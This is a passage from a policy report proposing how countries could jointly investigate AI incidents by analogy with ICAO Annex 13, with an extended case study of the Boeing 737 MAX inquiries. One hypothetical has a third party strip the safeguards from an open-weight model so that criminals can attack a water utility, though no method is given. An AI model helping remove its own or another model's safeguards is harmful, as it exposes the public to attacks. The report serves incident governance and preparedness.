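| State of Registry, Operator, Design or Manufacture (5.18) | Accredited representative and advisers | Take part in all aspects of the investigation |
| A state that supplies information, facilities or experts at the lead state's request (5.23) | Accredited representative and advisers | Take part, though the lead state may limit this to the matters that earned the state its place |
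| A state whose citizens died or suffered serious injuries (5.27) | Expert | Visit the scene, see facts approved for public release, hear about progress, and receive the Final Report |

The word "expert" is a little misleading. According to 2025 guidance from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, an expert has no right to join the investigation itself, see sensitive facts that the lead state has not published, or comment on draft reports. An expert's main job is to keep victims and their families informed.

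### How the United States takes part abroad

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, represents the United States in foreign investigations. The NTSB says the process begins when a foreign state notifies it of an accident or serious incident involving a US-registered, US-operated, US-designed or US-built aircraft. If the event may raise significant issues, the NTSB can designate an accredited representative and appoint technical advisers from its own specialists, American manufacturers and airlines, or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator. The NTSB works with the State Department when another country invites it to take part in an investigation.

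Under the governing regulation, 49 CFR 831.22 (reproduced in FindLaw's *International aviation investigations*), advisers work "at the direction and under the supervision" of the NTSB's representative, and while they do, they are subject to the agency's rules on handling investigative information. The regulation applies even when the United States designed or made only parts of the aircraft. In the Annex, a note to paragraph 5.18 only allows the country that designed or made the engines or major components to request participation.

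The FAA's role is worth copying. It certifies American aircraft, but it takes part in investigations only as an adviser to an agency that has no regulatory power over aircraft.

The United States routinely takes part in other countries' investigations. In a May 2025 letter accompanying the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025), the agency's chairwoman reported that it was taking part in more than 200 foreign aviation investigations as accredited representative, alongside more than 1,000 domestic investigations across all forms of transport. The agency expected to have 412 staff at the start of June. By the end of September 2024 it had assisted with more than 8,100 events abroad. The AAIB supplies accredited representatives or experts to between 50 and 100 overseas investigations a year. This volume probably matters as much as the rules, because investigators who deal with each other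 every month already know each other's procedures when a politically difficult case arises.

The NTSB's stated objectives are also quite self-interested. They are to find safety problems that affect American aviation, to learn lessons that prevent accidents at home, and to support credible investigations where American interests are at stake. Governments don't need special goodwill to give each other access if each expects to learn something it needs. Where the Annex doesn't apply, because the other country is not a party to the Convention or the aircraft is not civil, American law (831.22) lets the NTSB take part under any agreement between the two governments.

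Neither the United States nor China has an obvious AI equivalent of an independent air accident investigation authority. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department could host the U.S. side of an incident channel, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with frontier developers. For China, they suggest the Foreign Ministry, working with the Cyberspace Administration of China. These bodies are sensible choices for sending messages, but the Cyberspace Administration is China's lead AI regulator, so it could not also be the investigation authority under a rule like paragraph 3.2 of Annex 13. CAISI tests models under agreements with the companies that build them, which might make it hard for it to investigate those companies' failures impartially.

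*Beyond Training* argues that separating airlines, regulators and investigators is essential to aviation's record, and warns that without this separation operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicise them. The FAA's role suggests that both agencies could serve as advisers under an independent representative, though this would first require creating the independent body.

### Matching the roles to AI

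No published proposal appears to divide countries into a lead state and participants for AI incidents. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* comes closest. It proposes a dialogue that would include consultation and review after an incident, with subgroups that include technical officials and industry representatives, but it assigns no roles to the countries involved. Elmgren and Koh propose a voluntary channel for communication only, which would not cover attribution. Gomez and colleagues offer criteria only for deciding when an incident needs international coordination.

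The matches in the following table are therefore inferred from the text of Annex 13. The evidence column draws on *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which identifies three kinds of information that investigators are likely to need: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools it could use. The paper recommends that developers and deployers keep this information for investigators. The division of this information between countries is also an inference.

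| AI role | Closest aviation role | Evidence it is likely to have | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected state | State of Occurrence | Damaged systems, victims, witnesses | It may have no record of what the AI system did, and there may be many affected states |
| Deployer state | State of the Operator | Activity logs, instructions to the system, details of its tools | The deployer may be anonymous, or may be the developer itself |
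| Developer state | State of Design and State of Manufacture | Documentation, access to the original model, known faults | Its regulator has not certified the model, and the company may know nothing about later copies |
| Hosting state | None | Server records, customer accounts, the machines themselves | The computers may be spread over several countries |
| None | State of Registry | | No public register links a running copy of a model to a responsible owner |

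Under Chapter 5, the State of Registry leads when an accident is not located in any state, is first in line to take over a neglected investigation, and supplies information about the organizations that influenced the flight. An AI arrangement would have to give these jobs to another country. The deployer state seems the best candidate in most cases, since it can order the company that ran the system to produce its logs.

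AI models also have no type certificate, the approval a regulator gives an aircraft's design, so a government may join an investigation knowing little about the model. According to Elmgren and Koh, however, CAISI has agreements with major American laboratories to evaluate models before release, and the Cyberspace Administration oversees security assessments before deployment in China. These arrangements give the two governments some knowledge of a model in advance, but they do not amount to approving its design.

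The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies often deploy AI systems outside the jurisdiction where they were developed, and that harm may occur in yet another country. An incident's location can then reasonably be defined as where the computation ran, where the instructions came from, or where the damage occurred. The state where the damage occurred is the most sensible choice to lead the investigation, because it has the strongest reason to investigate thoroughly and because damage is usually the easiest of the three for a government to locate.

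### The extension to remotely piloted aircraft

Aviation recently had to deal with aircraft that may be controlled from another country. Since 26 November 2026, Annex 13 has covered remotely piloted aircraft that hold an airworthiness certificate under ICAO's rules, or whose operator is authorized under them. *Amendment to Annex 13 update* (Chakib, 2024), a presentation from ICAO's Middle East office, pointed out that remotely piloted aircraft are only a subset of unmanned aircraft. Many small drones have no international certificate or authorization and remain outside the requirement to investigate, though states may still investigate their accidents.

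The new text expands the definition of the State of Manufacture to include the country with jurisdiction over the company that did the final assembly of the remote pilot station, the equipment a pilot on the ground uses to fly the aircraft. Investigators are also entitled to examine the station, its data link to the aircraft, and the associated recordings.

Suppose a cargo drone crashes in Morocco. A Turkish company built the aircraft, a French company built the pilot station, and an Italian operator flew the drone from a control room in Spain. Morocco still leads the investigation, because the definition of the State of Occurrence has not changed. France may now appoint an accredited representative alongside Turkey. The control room's location alone does not give Spain a named role, but Spain must supply relevant information if Morocco asks for it, and may then appoint a representative under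 paragraph 5.23.

A country that hosts the data centre in an AI incident is in much the same position as Spain. ICAO gave a role to the maker of the control equipment but none to the country where the equipment stands. This is a reasonable precedent for treating a data centre's location as a source of evidence but not as a basis for leading the investigation. The restriction to certified or authorized aircraft is harder to apply to AI, because governments keep few lists of approved AI systems and a rule limited to those systems would exclude the copies most likely to cause trouble.

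The drone rules also took a long time. ICAO adapted its definition of an accident to unmanned aircraft in 2010, adopted the detailed provisions in March 2024, and gave states until November 2026 to apply them.

### A model served from the developer's own cloud

Suppose an American developer runs its model on its own servers in the United States, and a Brazilian electricity company uses it over the internet to schedule maintenance. The model shuts down the wrong substation, a hospital loses power and a patient dies.

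Brazil leads the investigation as the affected state. The United States is both the developer's state and the hosting state. Both companies have some claim to be the operator, the equivalent of the airline in aviation, because the American company ran the model and the Brazilian company gave it instructions and connected it to the grid.

The Brazilian authorities can question the electricity company and inspect its control systems, but getting answers from the American developer is harder because Brazilian law can compel a Brazilian company much more easily than an American one. A safety investigation would not assign liability, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes a similar split in liability law, where the responsibility of a local deployer may be fairly clear while that of the foreign company supplying the underlying model remains unsettled.

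The Annex 13 roles handle this case fairly well. Under a rule like paragraph 5.14, the United States would have to give Brazil any relevant information available to it. The developer's engineers would take part as advisers to an American representative and would have to disclose what they knew. Brazil could also delegate the examination of the logs to American investigators, with its own people present, and still lead the investigation, much as a state without the right laboratory does when it sends flight recorders abroad. All of this assumes that American law lets the government obtain the logs from the company, because the Annex cannot give it that power.

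If the hospital were in Shanghai, the roles would be the same but the politics would be much worse. A Chinese investigator-in-charge with unhampered access to "all relevant material" could ask to examine the model itself. The United States would almost certainly refuse, as China would if the positions were reversed. A realistic agreement between them would probably give the lead state access to logs and supervised tests of the system, but not to the model's weights. Even that would go well beyond the communication-only channel that Elmgren and Koh think is achievable.

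### An open-weight model altered by a third party

Suppose a Chinese laboratory publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download. An unknown person removes its safeguards and posts the altered copy, and a criminal group runs that copy on rented servers in Canada to attack a Polish water company.

Poland leads the investigation, but it may not know whom to notify. Its investigators first have to work out which model the attackers used, without the registration marks or serial number that would identify an aircraft. Even if they trace the model to the Chinese laboratory, the laboratory will have no logs, because it never ran the attackers' copy. It could still compare the altered copy with the original, which might show whether removing the safeguards made any difference.

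Annex 13 has no separate role for whoever modifies a design. Aviation has less need for one, because regulators approve major changes to an aircraft and keep records of who made them. *Physical AI* argues that shared investigation procedures should make it possible to connect an event with the organizations responsible for the model, the hardware, the integration and any later modifications. This would add a role for a modifier state. It would also make the developer state more like the country that built an aircraft's engines, which is useful to invite but not automatically central.

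If the modifier and the deployer are never identified, Canada has the most useful evidence. The company that rented out the servers may have payment records and copies of the attackers' files. Yet by analogy with the drone rules, a hosting state has no automatic right to take part in the investigation and has to supply information only when asked. Because rented servers can be wiped in minutes, an AI agreement ought to oblige the hosting state to preserve data as soon as it hears of an incident. The agreement should probably give that state an accredited representative in return.

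Since the attack was deliberate, a rule modelled on paragraph 5.11 would require the investigator-in-charge to inform the security authorities immediately. Polish police would then pursue the attackers while safety investigators tried to find out why the model could do what it did.

### One incident in ten countries

Suppose an American developer updates a model it serves to pharmacies in ten countries, and the new version miscalculates children's doses. The errors harm patients in all ten countries within a week.

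Applied literally, paragraph 5.1 would produce ten lead states. Each would ask the developer for the same logs and want to interview the same engineers, and the ten reports might give different causes. Annex 13 has no rule for choosing among the ten states because an aircraft normally comes down in one place. The countries would also have to agree that they were investigating the same incident. Gomez and colleagues' criteria would group the cases by their shared root cause. But the same paper cites a finding by the OECD, a policy organization of mostly wealthy countries, that laws and databases differ significantly in how they define an AI incident, including on whether harm must have occurred.

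Countries could adapt the Annex's rule for crashes on the high seas and give the lead to the state most closely connected to the machine. That would be the United States, where the evidence is, but it would then be investigating one of its own companies on behalf of ten injured countries. Alternatively, the ten could use the Annex's option to delegate and hand the whole investigation to one of their number or to a regional body. This would keep the lead away from the developer's government, but they would have to agree on it within days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that international coordination can involve protracted negotiations among countries with different priorities.

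It seems best to split the work. Each country would investigate the harm on its own territory, where the patients and pharmacists are, and one affected state would investigate the common cause at the developer. Aviation already allows a similar division, since paragraph 5.1 of Annex 13 permits a state to delegate "any part" of an investigation.

The other nine countries would still need a place in the central investigation. Full rights under paragraph 5.25 would send nine foreign teams into one company's offices. The rights of an expert under paragraph 5.27 would be too weak, because those countries would see only what the lead state had approved for publication while the faulty model might still be running in their pharmacies. Paragraph 5.23 falls between the two. It gives a country that supplies evidence about its own cases a representative, whose access the lead state may limit to related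 matters. A pilot writing for CircleID about SAFE, an AI incident reporting system with its own members, prefers an even narrower role for public-interest institutions, with a say in the categories and in how lessons are shared but no veto or access to confidential reports. That is unlikely to be enough for governments whose citizens have been hurt.

If the ten countries failed to agree on a lead, a default rule could give the role to the affected state with the most deaths and serious injuries reported within a fixed number of days of the first notification. The 30 days in paragraph 5.1.3 would be too long, because by then the developer would probably have replaced the model and some of the logs might be gone.

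## How foreign investigators took part in the Boeing 737 MAX inquiries

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people in total. Lion Air flight 610 went into the sea off Java on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 hit a field near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. In both crashes, Boeing's software pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The investigations therefore tested how Annex 13 works when the product is at fault and the people who understand it come from the company and country that made it.

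Each aircraft crashed in the country where it was registered, so Article 26 gave the United States no right to take part. It was entitled to take part only under Annex 13, as the State of Design and Manufacture.

### Who took part

| | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 189 | 157 |
| Lead authority | KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee | EAIB, Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau |
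| Accredited representatives | United States, Australia, Singapore, Malaysia | United States, France |
| Advisers to the US representative | FAA, Boeing, General Electric | FAA, Boeing, General Electric |
| Where the recorders were read | Jakarta | Le Bourget, near Paris |
| Preliminary report | November 2018 | 4 April 2019 |
| Final report | 25 October 2019 | 23 December 2022 |
| Causes found | Nine contributing factors, from design to crew performance | The software's activation as the only probable cause |

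According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report on the Lion Air crash, Australia and Singapore took part because they provided assistance, and Malaysia because it provided information. Investigators from Saudi Arabia observed the search for the recorders. Searchers recovered the flight data recorder's memory unit on 1 November, three days after the crash. Indonesian investigators read it at their own facility, with the American, Australian and Singaporean representatives and Boeing taking part. The unit held about 69 hours of data from 19 flights. Searchers did not recover the cockpit voice recorder from the seabed until January 2019.

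Ethiopia asked France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, to read the crashed plane's damaged recorders. Good Morning America's *Authorities download cockpit recording from doomed Ethiopian Airlines flight* reported that Ethiopia lacked the equipment to do so. The BEA copied the cockpit audio and gave it to the Ethiopian investigators without listening to it. In return for its help, France could appoint an accredited representative.

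In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* (2019), Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, told the US Senate that NTSB investigators had seen all the investigative data in both the Indonesian and Ethiopian inquiries. He also said that the two countries controlled the release of all information about their investigations.

### What the software did

The MAX had new engines, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing's remedy included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Sumwalt's testimony describes how it worked:

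1. A vane on the outside of the aircraft measured the angle of attack.
2. If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on their control wheels.
4. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

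MCAS stops when the measured angle of attack falls, but a faulty sensor can keep reading high whatever the aircraft does, so MCAS keeps acting. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The left sensor on the Lion Air jet read about 21° too high, most likely because a repair company had calibrated it wrongly. On the last flight, the recorder registered at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs by the pilots.

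KNKT traced the weakness to decisions made during development. Boeing first limited each MCAS command to 0.6° of stabilizer movement, out of a possible 4.2° nose-down, and raised the limit to 2.5° after flight tests. Two uncorrected commands could then move the stabilizer to its nose-down limit, which would previously have taken seven. Boeing classified an unintended activation as "Major", which does not require the detailed failure analysis reserved for "Hazardous" and "Catastrophic" failures. KNKT thought that analysis could have exposed the danger of relying on one sensor. The "Major" rating depended on pilots responding correctly within three seconds. Boeing never tested an unintended 2.5° movement in a simulator.

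KNKT acknowledged that Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed FAA guidance and industry practice, so the fault lay partly in that guidance and practice.

Pilots could not look up MCAS in the flight crew manual because Boeing proposed leaving it out in March 2016 and the FAA agreed. Boeing argued that MCAS worked automatically in the background and that existing procedures covered any failure. A software error also disabled the alert that should have warned crews when the two angle-of-attack vanes gave different readings.

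The flight data recorder could show investigators in Jakarta that the stabilizer moved without a command from the pilots, but not why Boeing had relied on a single angle-of-attack vane, how it had rated the hazard, or what it had told the FAA. To answer those questions, KNKT needed Boeing's certification papers and engineering simulator, and Americans who could explain them. KNKT's final report reprints almost forty pages by an NTSB specialist in system safety and certification.

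Even the FAA, the American regulator, had incomplete information. Boeing told the FAA's flight test staff about the higher limit but did not update the stabilizer safety assessment, so KNKT concluded that the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about it. An AI developer's government would probably know even less about the developer's system than the FAA knew about the 737 MAX.

### The flight the evening before

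Another crew had met the same fault on 28 October while flying the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta. It took them 12 MCAS activations and about 3 minutes 40 seconds to work out that they should switch off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer and trim the aircraft by hand.

KNKT considered this flight a serious incident that required an investigation, but nobody reported it to KNKT in time. The captain recorded the speed and altitude warnings in the maintenance log but left out the continuous stall warning and the use of the cut-out switches, which would have helped the mechanics most. He also sent a report to the airline's safety department overnight, and the department acknowledged it at about 8.30 a.m., two hours after the crash.

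Under Annex 13, Indonesia would have had to notify the United States of a serious incident. The aircraft took off again only about seven and a half hours after landing, so notification would hardly have helped. A complete log entry might have kept the aircraft on the ground. The captain didn't write one because he did not understand how the symptoms were related, and nobody had told him that MCAS existed. Users of AI systems will often report failures incompletely too.

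### What other countries learned between the crashes

KNKT's dates show that information moved quickly after the Lion Air crash. On 6 November 2018, five days after the flight data recorder was recovered, Boeing issued a bulletin on uncommanded nose-down trim caused by a false angle-of-attack reading, and the FAA told foreign aviation authorities what it planned to do. The next day the FAA sent an emergency directive to owners and operators of the MAX. On 11 November Boeing wrote to all operators of the MAX and the previous generation of 737 about stall warning and "pitch augmentation". Indonesia's own directive was in force at Lion Air by 15 November, and KNKT published its preliminary report, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2018), later that month.

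Sumwalt credited Annex 13 with this speed because it gave the NTSB, the FAA and Boeing early access to the evidence. That seems fair for the warning. The FAA and Boeing sent it through the regulators' normal channels, without waiting for KNKT to reach a conclusion about the causes.

The advice was weaker. It told crews to recognise the problem and use the existing checklist for a runaway stabilizer, so safety still depended on pilots reacting as Boeing had assumed, which the crew in the first crash had not done. The FAA's risk review had found that the fleet needed immediate action, and the agency chose to change the procedure while Boeing rewrote the software. The new version would compare both vanes, act only once for each high reading, and never command more than pilots could counter by pulling back. The FAA ran simulator tests in November and December and reviewed a certification plan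 in January, but the fix was not yet in service when the second crash happened, 132 days after the first.

Foreign regulators could have gone further on their own territory, but Boeing, which had designed MCAS, and the FAA, which had approved it, were best placed to judge the danger. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a study by regulators from several countries, later recommended that the FAA review how it analyses risk and takes interim action after a fatal accident, and that it share safety information with other countries as fully as possible.

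The warning reached Ethiopian Airlines. According to BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, the airline sent the MCAS information to its pilots through an electronic document system that it could not use to check whether they had read and understood it.

On 10 March the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5° shortly after take-off, while the right one never exceeded 15.3°. MCAS commanded nose-down trim four times. The crew moved the cut-out switches, as the November advice recommended, but the aircraft was already out of trim and flying very fast. They reported that manual trim was not working. The fourth command moved the stabilizer, so its electric motor must have been running again by then. The aircraft hit the ground about six minutes after take-off.

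### The dispute over the Ethiopian final report

Ethiopia consulted the NTSB and the BEA on a draft of its final report from January 2021. Both asked for a fuller analysis of crew performance. Still unsatisfied after these exchanges, they asked Ethiopia to append their comments, as Annex 13 entitles participating states to do.

Ethiopia published the report on 23 December 2022 without appending the comments from the NTSB and the BEA. The report linked to a BEA document, but the BEA said this was not the version it had asked Ethiopia to attach. The NTSB then released its own comments, a step it called unusual (NTSB, 2022), and the BEA also put its comments online. The NTSB added further objections in January 2023 (NTSB, 2023).

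Flightradar24 summarised the Ethiopian report as naming MCAS as the sole probable cause. When Ethiopia published the report, the head of the investigation, Amdeye Ayalew, blamed Boeing for failing to disclose problems with MCAS early enough (Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737-8 Max* (2022)). This criticism has a lot of merit, because the aircraft had no redundancy against a failed angle-of-attack vane and the pilots' manuals had no entry for MCAS, which was pushing the nose down.

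The BEA agreed with Ethiopia about what MCAS had contributed but disagreed about the crew's role, above all in the minute or so between the sensor failure and the first MCAS activation. The pilots should have responded to the stall warning by disconnecting the autopilot and the automatic throttle. Instead the captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, and the engines stayed at take-off power. The aircraft exceeded the 340-knot limit, which helped make the forces on the controls unmanageable. The first officer had about 300 flying hours and seemed overwhelmed. The BEA added that the published extracts from the cockpit recording left out passages that showed his difficulties.

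It wanted these points listed among the contributing factors, along with how the airline distributed the MCAS information. It said only that the crew's actions "played a role". Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported that some people involved in the investigation thought pilot performance had mattered even more than the design.

The two sides also disagreed about why the vane failed. According to the NTSB, the Ethiopian report blamed electrical problems that dated from the aircraft's production and had caused the sensor's heater to fail. The NTSB and the BEA thought a foreign object, most likely a bird, had struck the vane and broken it off. The cause affects who bears responsibility, since a production defect points to Boeing and a bird strike might point to the airport.

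The evidence for a bird strike came from wind tunnel tests, modelling and a fracture analysis by the sensor's manufacturer, which had an interest in that conclusion. The BEA says the EAIB received the results in September 2019. The recorded data also fits an impact better, because the vane read normally during the take-off roll and then jumped to its extreme value in under a second. On the evidence the three agencies have published, the American and French explanation seems more likely. The cause makes little difference to the assessment of MCAS's design, because a system that relies on one vane is vulnerable to both bird strikes and faulty wiring.

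All the governments involved had interests at stake. Ethiopia led the investigation and also owned the airline. The United States was defending, in part, its largest aircraft manufacturer. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* notes that, the day before the report came out, the US Export-Import Bank finalised $281 million in loan guarantees for the airline's purchase of more MAX jets. France is harder to accuse of bias because it is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival, although a French company owns half of the venture that makes the MAX's engines. The agreement between the French and American agencies is the best reason to take their criticism of the report seriously.

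The Lion Air report shows that a lead state can examine both the aircraft's design and the crew's performance. Indonesia's investigator, KNKT, criticised the design, the certification, the sensor repair, the maintenance records, and the pilots' handling and communication, even though the airline was Indonesian. KNKT finished in just under a year, while the Ethiopian report took three years and nine months.

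### The groundings and the joint certification review

Regulators acted separately from the accident investigators, and faster. China's civil aviation authority told its airlines to stop flying the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash. The FAA followed on 13 March. It told KNKT that it acted after a comparison of the flight paths and physical evidence from the site had suggested a link between the accidents. China had acted only on the resemblance between the accidents. It needed no right under Annex 13 to do this, since a state controls its own airlines and airspace.

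During the worldwide grounding, which lasted about 20 months, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, led 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. These authorities came from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but Ethiopia's did not take part.

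The team met in person for a total of four weeks and spent two of them going through certification documents and data that Boeing held. Chinese officials belonged to this team, which examined an American company's internal compliance papers at the FAA's invitation. The FAA chose its own members from people who had not worked on certifying the MAX.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. The FAA had delegated a high percentage of approvals to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, and the team heard of signs that these employees were under undue pressure. The team accepted delegation as normal practice around the world, provided the regulator keeps enough experienced staff to supervise it. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019), reporting on the review,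 said that Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators.

The FAA did not ask the review team to examine the whole aircraft or to advise on when the MAX should fly again. The team did not need a consensus to make recommendations, which probably made it easier for rival governments to work on the same team. The regulators of China, Canada, Europe and Brazil later each evaluated Boeing's redesign for themselves.

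This is the most encouraging precedent here for cooperation between the United States and China on AI, but the incentives were unusual. Chinese airlines flew the MAX, and Boeing needed foreign regulators to let the plane fly again. American AI companies mostly don't offer their models in China, so Washington would have less to gain from letting Chinese officials join an investigation. Documents showing that a flight control system meets published standards are also less sensitive than information about how a company trains its best model.

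### Boeing's position and an AI developer's

If an AI model caused harm abroad, its developer would be in much the same position as Boeing. Only the developer could fully explain the product, and doing so might seriously harm the company. Annex 13 dealt with part of this problem.

Annex 13 kept the lead outside the United States. Indonesia's KNKT relied on Boeing's documents and simulator but still called the design and certification of MCAS inadequate. It could do so because the flight data recorder gave it a record that Boeing had not written, which let it compare Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds with what two crews had done. After an AI incident, the developer often holds both the record and the explanation, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach. An AI agreement should therefore let the lead state's investigators be present when the developer extracts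 its logs, or have someone other than the developer keep a copy.

Under Annex 13, Boeing's engineers also worked under the NTSB, which does not certify aircraft. In September 2019 the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations, which faulted the assumptions about pilots that Boeing had made and the FAA had accepted. The NTSB thus criticised its own country's certification process before either investigation had published its final report. This safeguard depends on having an investigative agency separate from the regulator, which neither the United States nor China yet has for AI.

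The arrangement did not fully remove the conflict of interest. One of the two FAA advisers sent to Indonesia was a test pilot who had experience evaluating the MAX for certification. He was probably sent because he knew the aircraft, but he might also have had to defend his own judgement. The joint review avoided this problem by excluding everyone who had worked on the MAX. Such exclusions are easier for aircraft than for a new AI model that few outsiders understand.

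Australia and Singapore also gave Indonesia expertise from outside the manufacturer's country, and France did the same for Ethiopia. In an AI incident involving the United States and China, a third country with its own capable model testers could provide similar help. If the two governments later disagreed about the findings, that country's account would be more credible than either of theirs.

Annex 13 did little about secrecy before the accident, because its rights of access begin only after something has gone wrong. By then, 189 people had died in an aircraft with an automatic function that their pilots had never heard of. AI products also contain parts that customers cannot see, such as filters that block some requests or rules that send others to a different model. If one of these caused harm, a foreign hospital or bank would see only that the system had behaved strangely. The developer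 state's first reply to a notification should therefore list every automatic function that could have affected the result, including any missing from the public documentation.

Annex 13 gave no one outside the United States a say in the FAA's decision to let the MAX keep flying after the first crash. Other countries received the advice to pilots but could not easily test the judgement behind it. An AI agreement could require the developer state to send its advice with a risk assessment that covers how long a fix will take and what could go wrong in the meantime. Each government could then decide whether to suspend use of the product at home, as China did with the MAX in March 2019.

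## Preserving evidence and limiting how it may be used

Indonesia could challenge Boeing's assumptions about pilots because it had flight recorder data and did not have to rely on Boeing's account. Annex 13 is meant to get such evidence intact to the state leading the investigation, and it limits how the evidence may then be used. An AI agreement would need similar rules, but it would first have to require companies to keep the evidence.

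### Securing the wreckage and the recorders

Under paragraph 3.3 of ICAO Annex 13, the State of Occurrence must take all reasonable measures to protect the evidence and keep the aircraft in safe custody for as long as necessary for the investigation. It must photograph or otherwise preserve any evidence that might be lost, and protect the aircraft from damage, theft, deterioration and unauthorized access.

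Under paragraph 3.4, the States of Registry, Design and Manufacture and the State of the Operator can ask that everything stay undisturbed until their accredited representative has inspected it. The State of Occurrence must comply as far as reasonably practicable. After the hypothetical runway accident in Portugal, Canada could ask that the jet stay where it stopped, but Portugal could tow it away if it obstructed other aircraft.

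Paragraph 5.4.3 requires a state to ensure that investigations have unrestricted access to all available evidence without delay. ICAO made this a binding Standard only in 2018. Investigators may need the rule most when their own country's police want the same wreckage. Under paragraph 5.10, the lead state must recognise the need to coordinate its investigation with the police inquiry. A note suggests that a judicial official carry the recorder to the laboratory, so that the court keeps custody while the investigators extract the data.

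The lead state must have the recorders read without delay. If it lacks the equipment, paragraph 5.7.1 recommends using another state's laboratory, taking into account what the laboratory can do, how soon, and where it is. Ethiopia, for example, sent the recorders from flight 302 to France.

Under paragraph 5.14.2, any state that has data from the aircraft's recorders must give all of it to the lead state without delay, and may not disclose it without that state's express consent. The rule covers foreign laboratories and governments that obtained the data by other means. If the aircraft flew on and landed elsewhere, as in the example of the Latvian crew who nearly ran out of fuel over Portugal, the State of Registry or the State of the Operator must supply the recorder data when the lead state asks.

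Two more rules restrict disclosure. Under paragraph 6.2, no state may circulate draft reports or investigation documents without the consent of the state leading the investigation, unless that state has already released them. Paragraph 5.26 lets accredited representatives report to their own governments to support safety action, but not publish what they learn. A government could therefore ground an aircraft type because of confidential data and be unable to show the public its reasons.

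### Protected records and the balancing test

Paragraph 5.12 lists records that the lead state may not release for purposes other than accident investigation, except after a formal decision:

- cockpit voice recordings, cockpit video, and transcripts of either
- statements that investigators took from witnesses and others
- communications between people involved in operating the aircraft
- medical or private information about the people involved
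- air traffic control recordings and transcripts
- the analysis and opinions of investigators and accredited representatives
- the draft Final Report

Annex 13's list of protected records does not include raw data from the flight data recorder, although paragraph 5.14.2 restricts its disclosure by other states. The list mostly protects records of what people said and thought, and leaves out records of what the aircraft did. States may add to the list, and ICAO recommends that they consider whether to do so.

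Each state designates a "competent authority", which may be a court, to decide formally whether to release a record. The authority may release it only if the benefit outweighs the likely domestic and international harm to the current investigation and future ones. ICAO's *Manual on Accident and Incident Investigation Policies and Procedures* (2019) describes this balancing test as a choice between competing public interests.

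Before a record can be used in legal proceedings, Appendix 2 of the Annex requires the authority to be satisfied that a disputed fact that matters to the case cannot be determined without it. Suppose the passenger who broke a leg in Portugal sues the airline and asks for the cockpit recording to prove that the jet landed too fast. If the flight data already settles the speed, the request fails at this step.

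If the request passes, the authority considers why the record was created, how the requester intends to use it, whom disclosure would harm, whether a summary would be enough, and whether lives are urgently at risk. It also considers whether the record reasonably indicates gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent.

Paragraph 5.4.1 of the Annex also requires safety investigations to be separate from proceedings that apportion blame or liability. States can achieve this by using different experts for each. ICAO recommends that states consider not compelling investigators to give opinions on blame in court. ICAO's reason for all these protections is that people may not cooperate next time if they see their evidence used against them or published.

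### When courts and prosecutors get the evidence anyway

One objection is that a promise of confidentiality means little if a prosecutor can override it. In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 deliberately crashed the plane in the French Alps, killing 150 people. Two days later the public prosecutor in Marseille described the contents of the cockpit voice recording at a press conference, about a year before the BEA published its final report.

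That case also supports disclosure. The recording pointed to a mass killing, which would weigh in favour of release under today's balancing test, and the next day Europe's aviation regulator recommended that two people always be in the cockpit. It is less clear that the public needed so much detail so soon.

Annex 13 does not promise immunity. Paragraph 5.12.4 requires states to send requests for records to the original source where possible, and ICAO recommends that investigators keep only copies. A court can still get a maintenance log from the airline, but it should find it much harder to get what a mechanic told investigators about that log. This division seems right, though it depends on national law.

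American law differs from Annex 13 on which evidence stays confidential. The FAA's *GEN 1.7*, which lists the differences the United States has notified to ICAO, explains that the law requires public reporting of the facts and causes of every civil aircraft accident. Witness statements and air traffic transcripts therefore generally become public. The law prohibits public release of cockpit audio and video, but courts can order their disclosure for purposes other than accident investigation. The NTSB is still able to investigate, which suggests that cooperation may depend less on secrecy than on investigators having no power to punish anyone.

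The United States has also notified differences from Annex 13 that affect foreign partners. It supports the lead state's control over information in principle, but its rules on public access do not require that state's consent. In foreign investigations, the NTSB and agencies that receive information from it must withhold the records until the lead state issues its Final Report or two years after the accident, whichever comes first. Data from China Eastern flight 5735, which crashed in March 2022, became public in the United States under these rules. The United States also excludes foreign representatives from its deliberations on causes and accepts written submissions instead.

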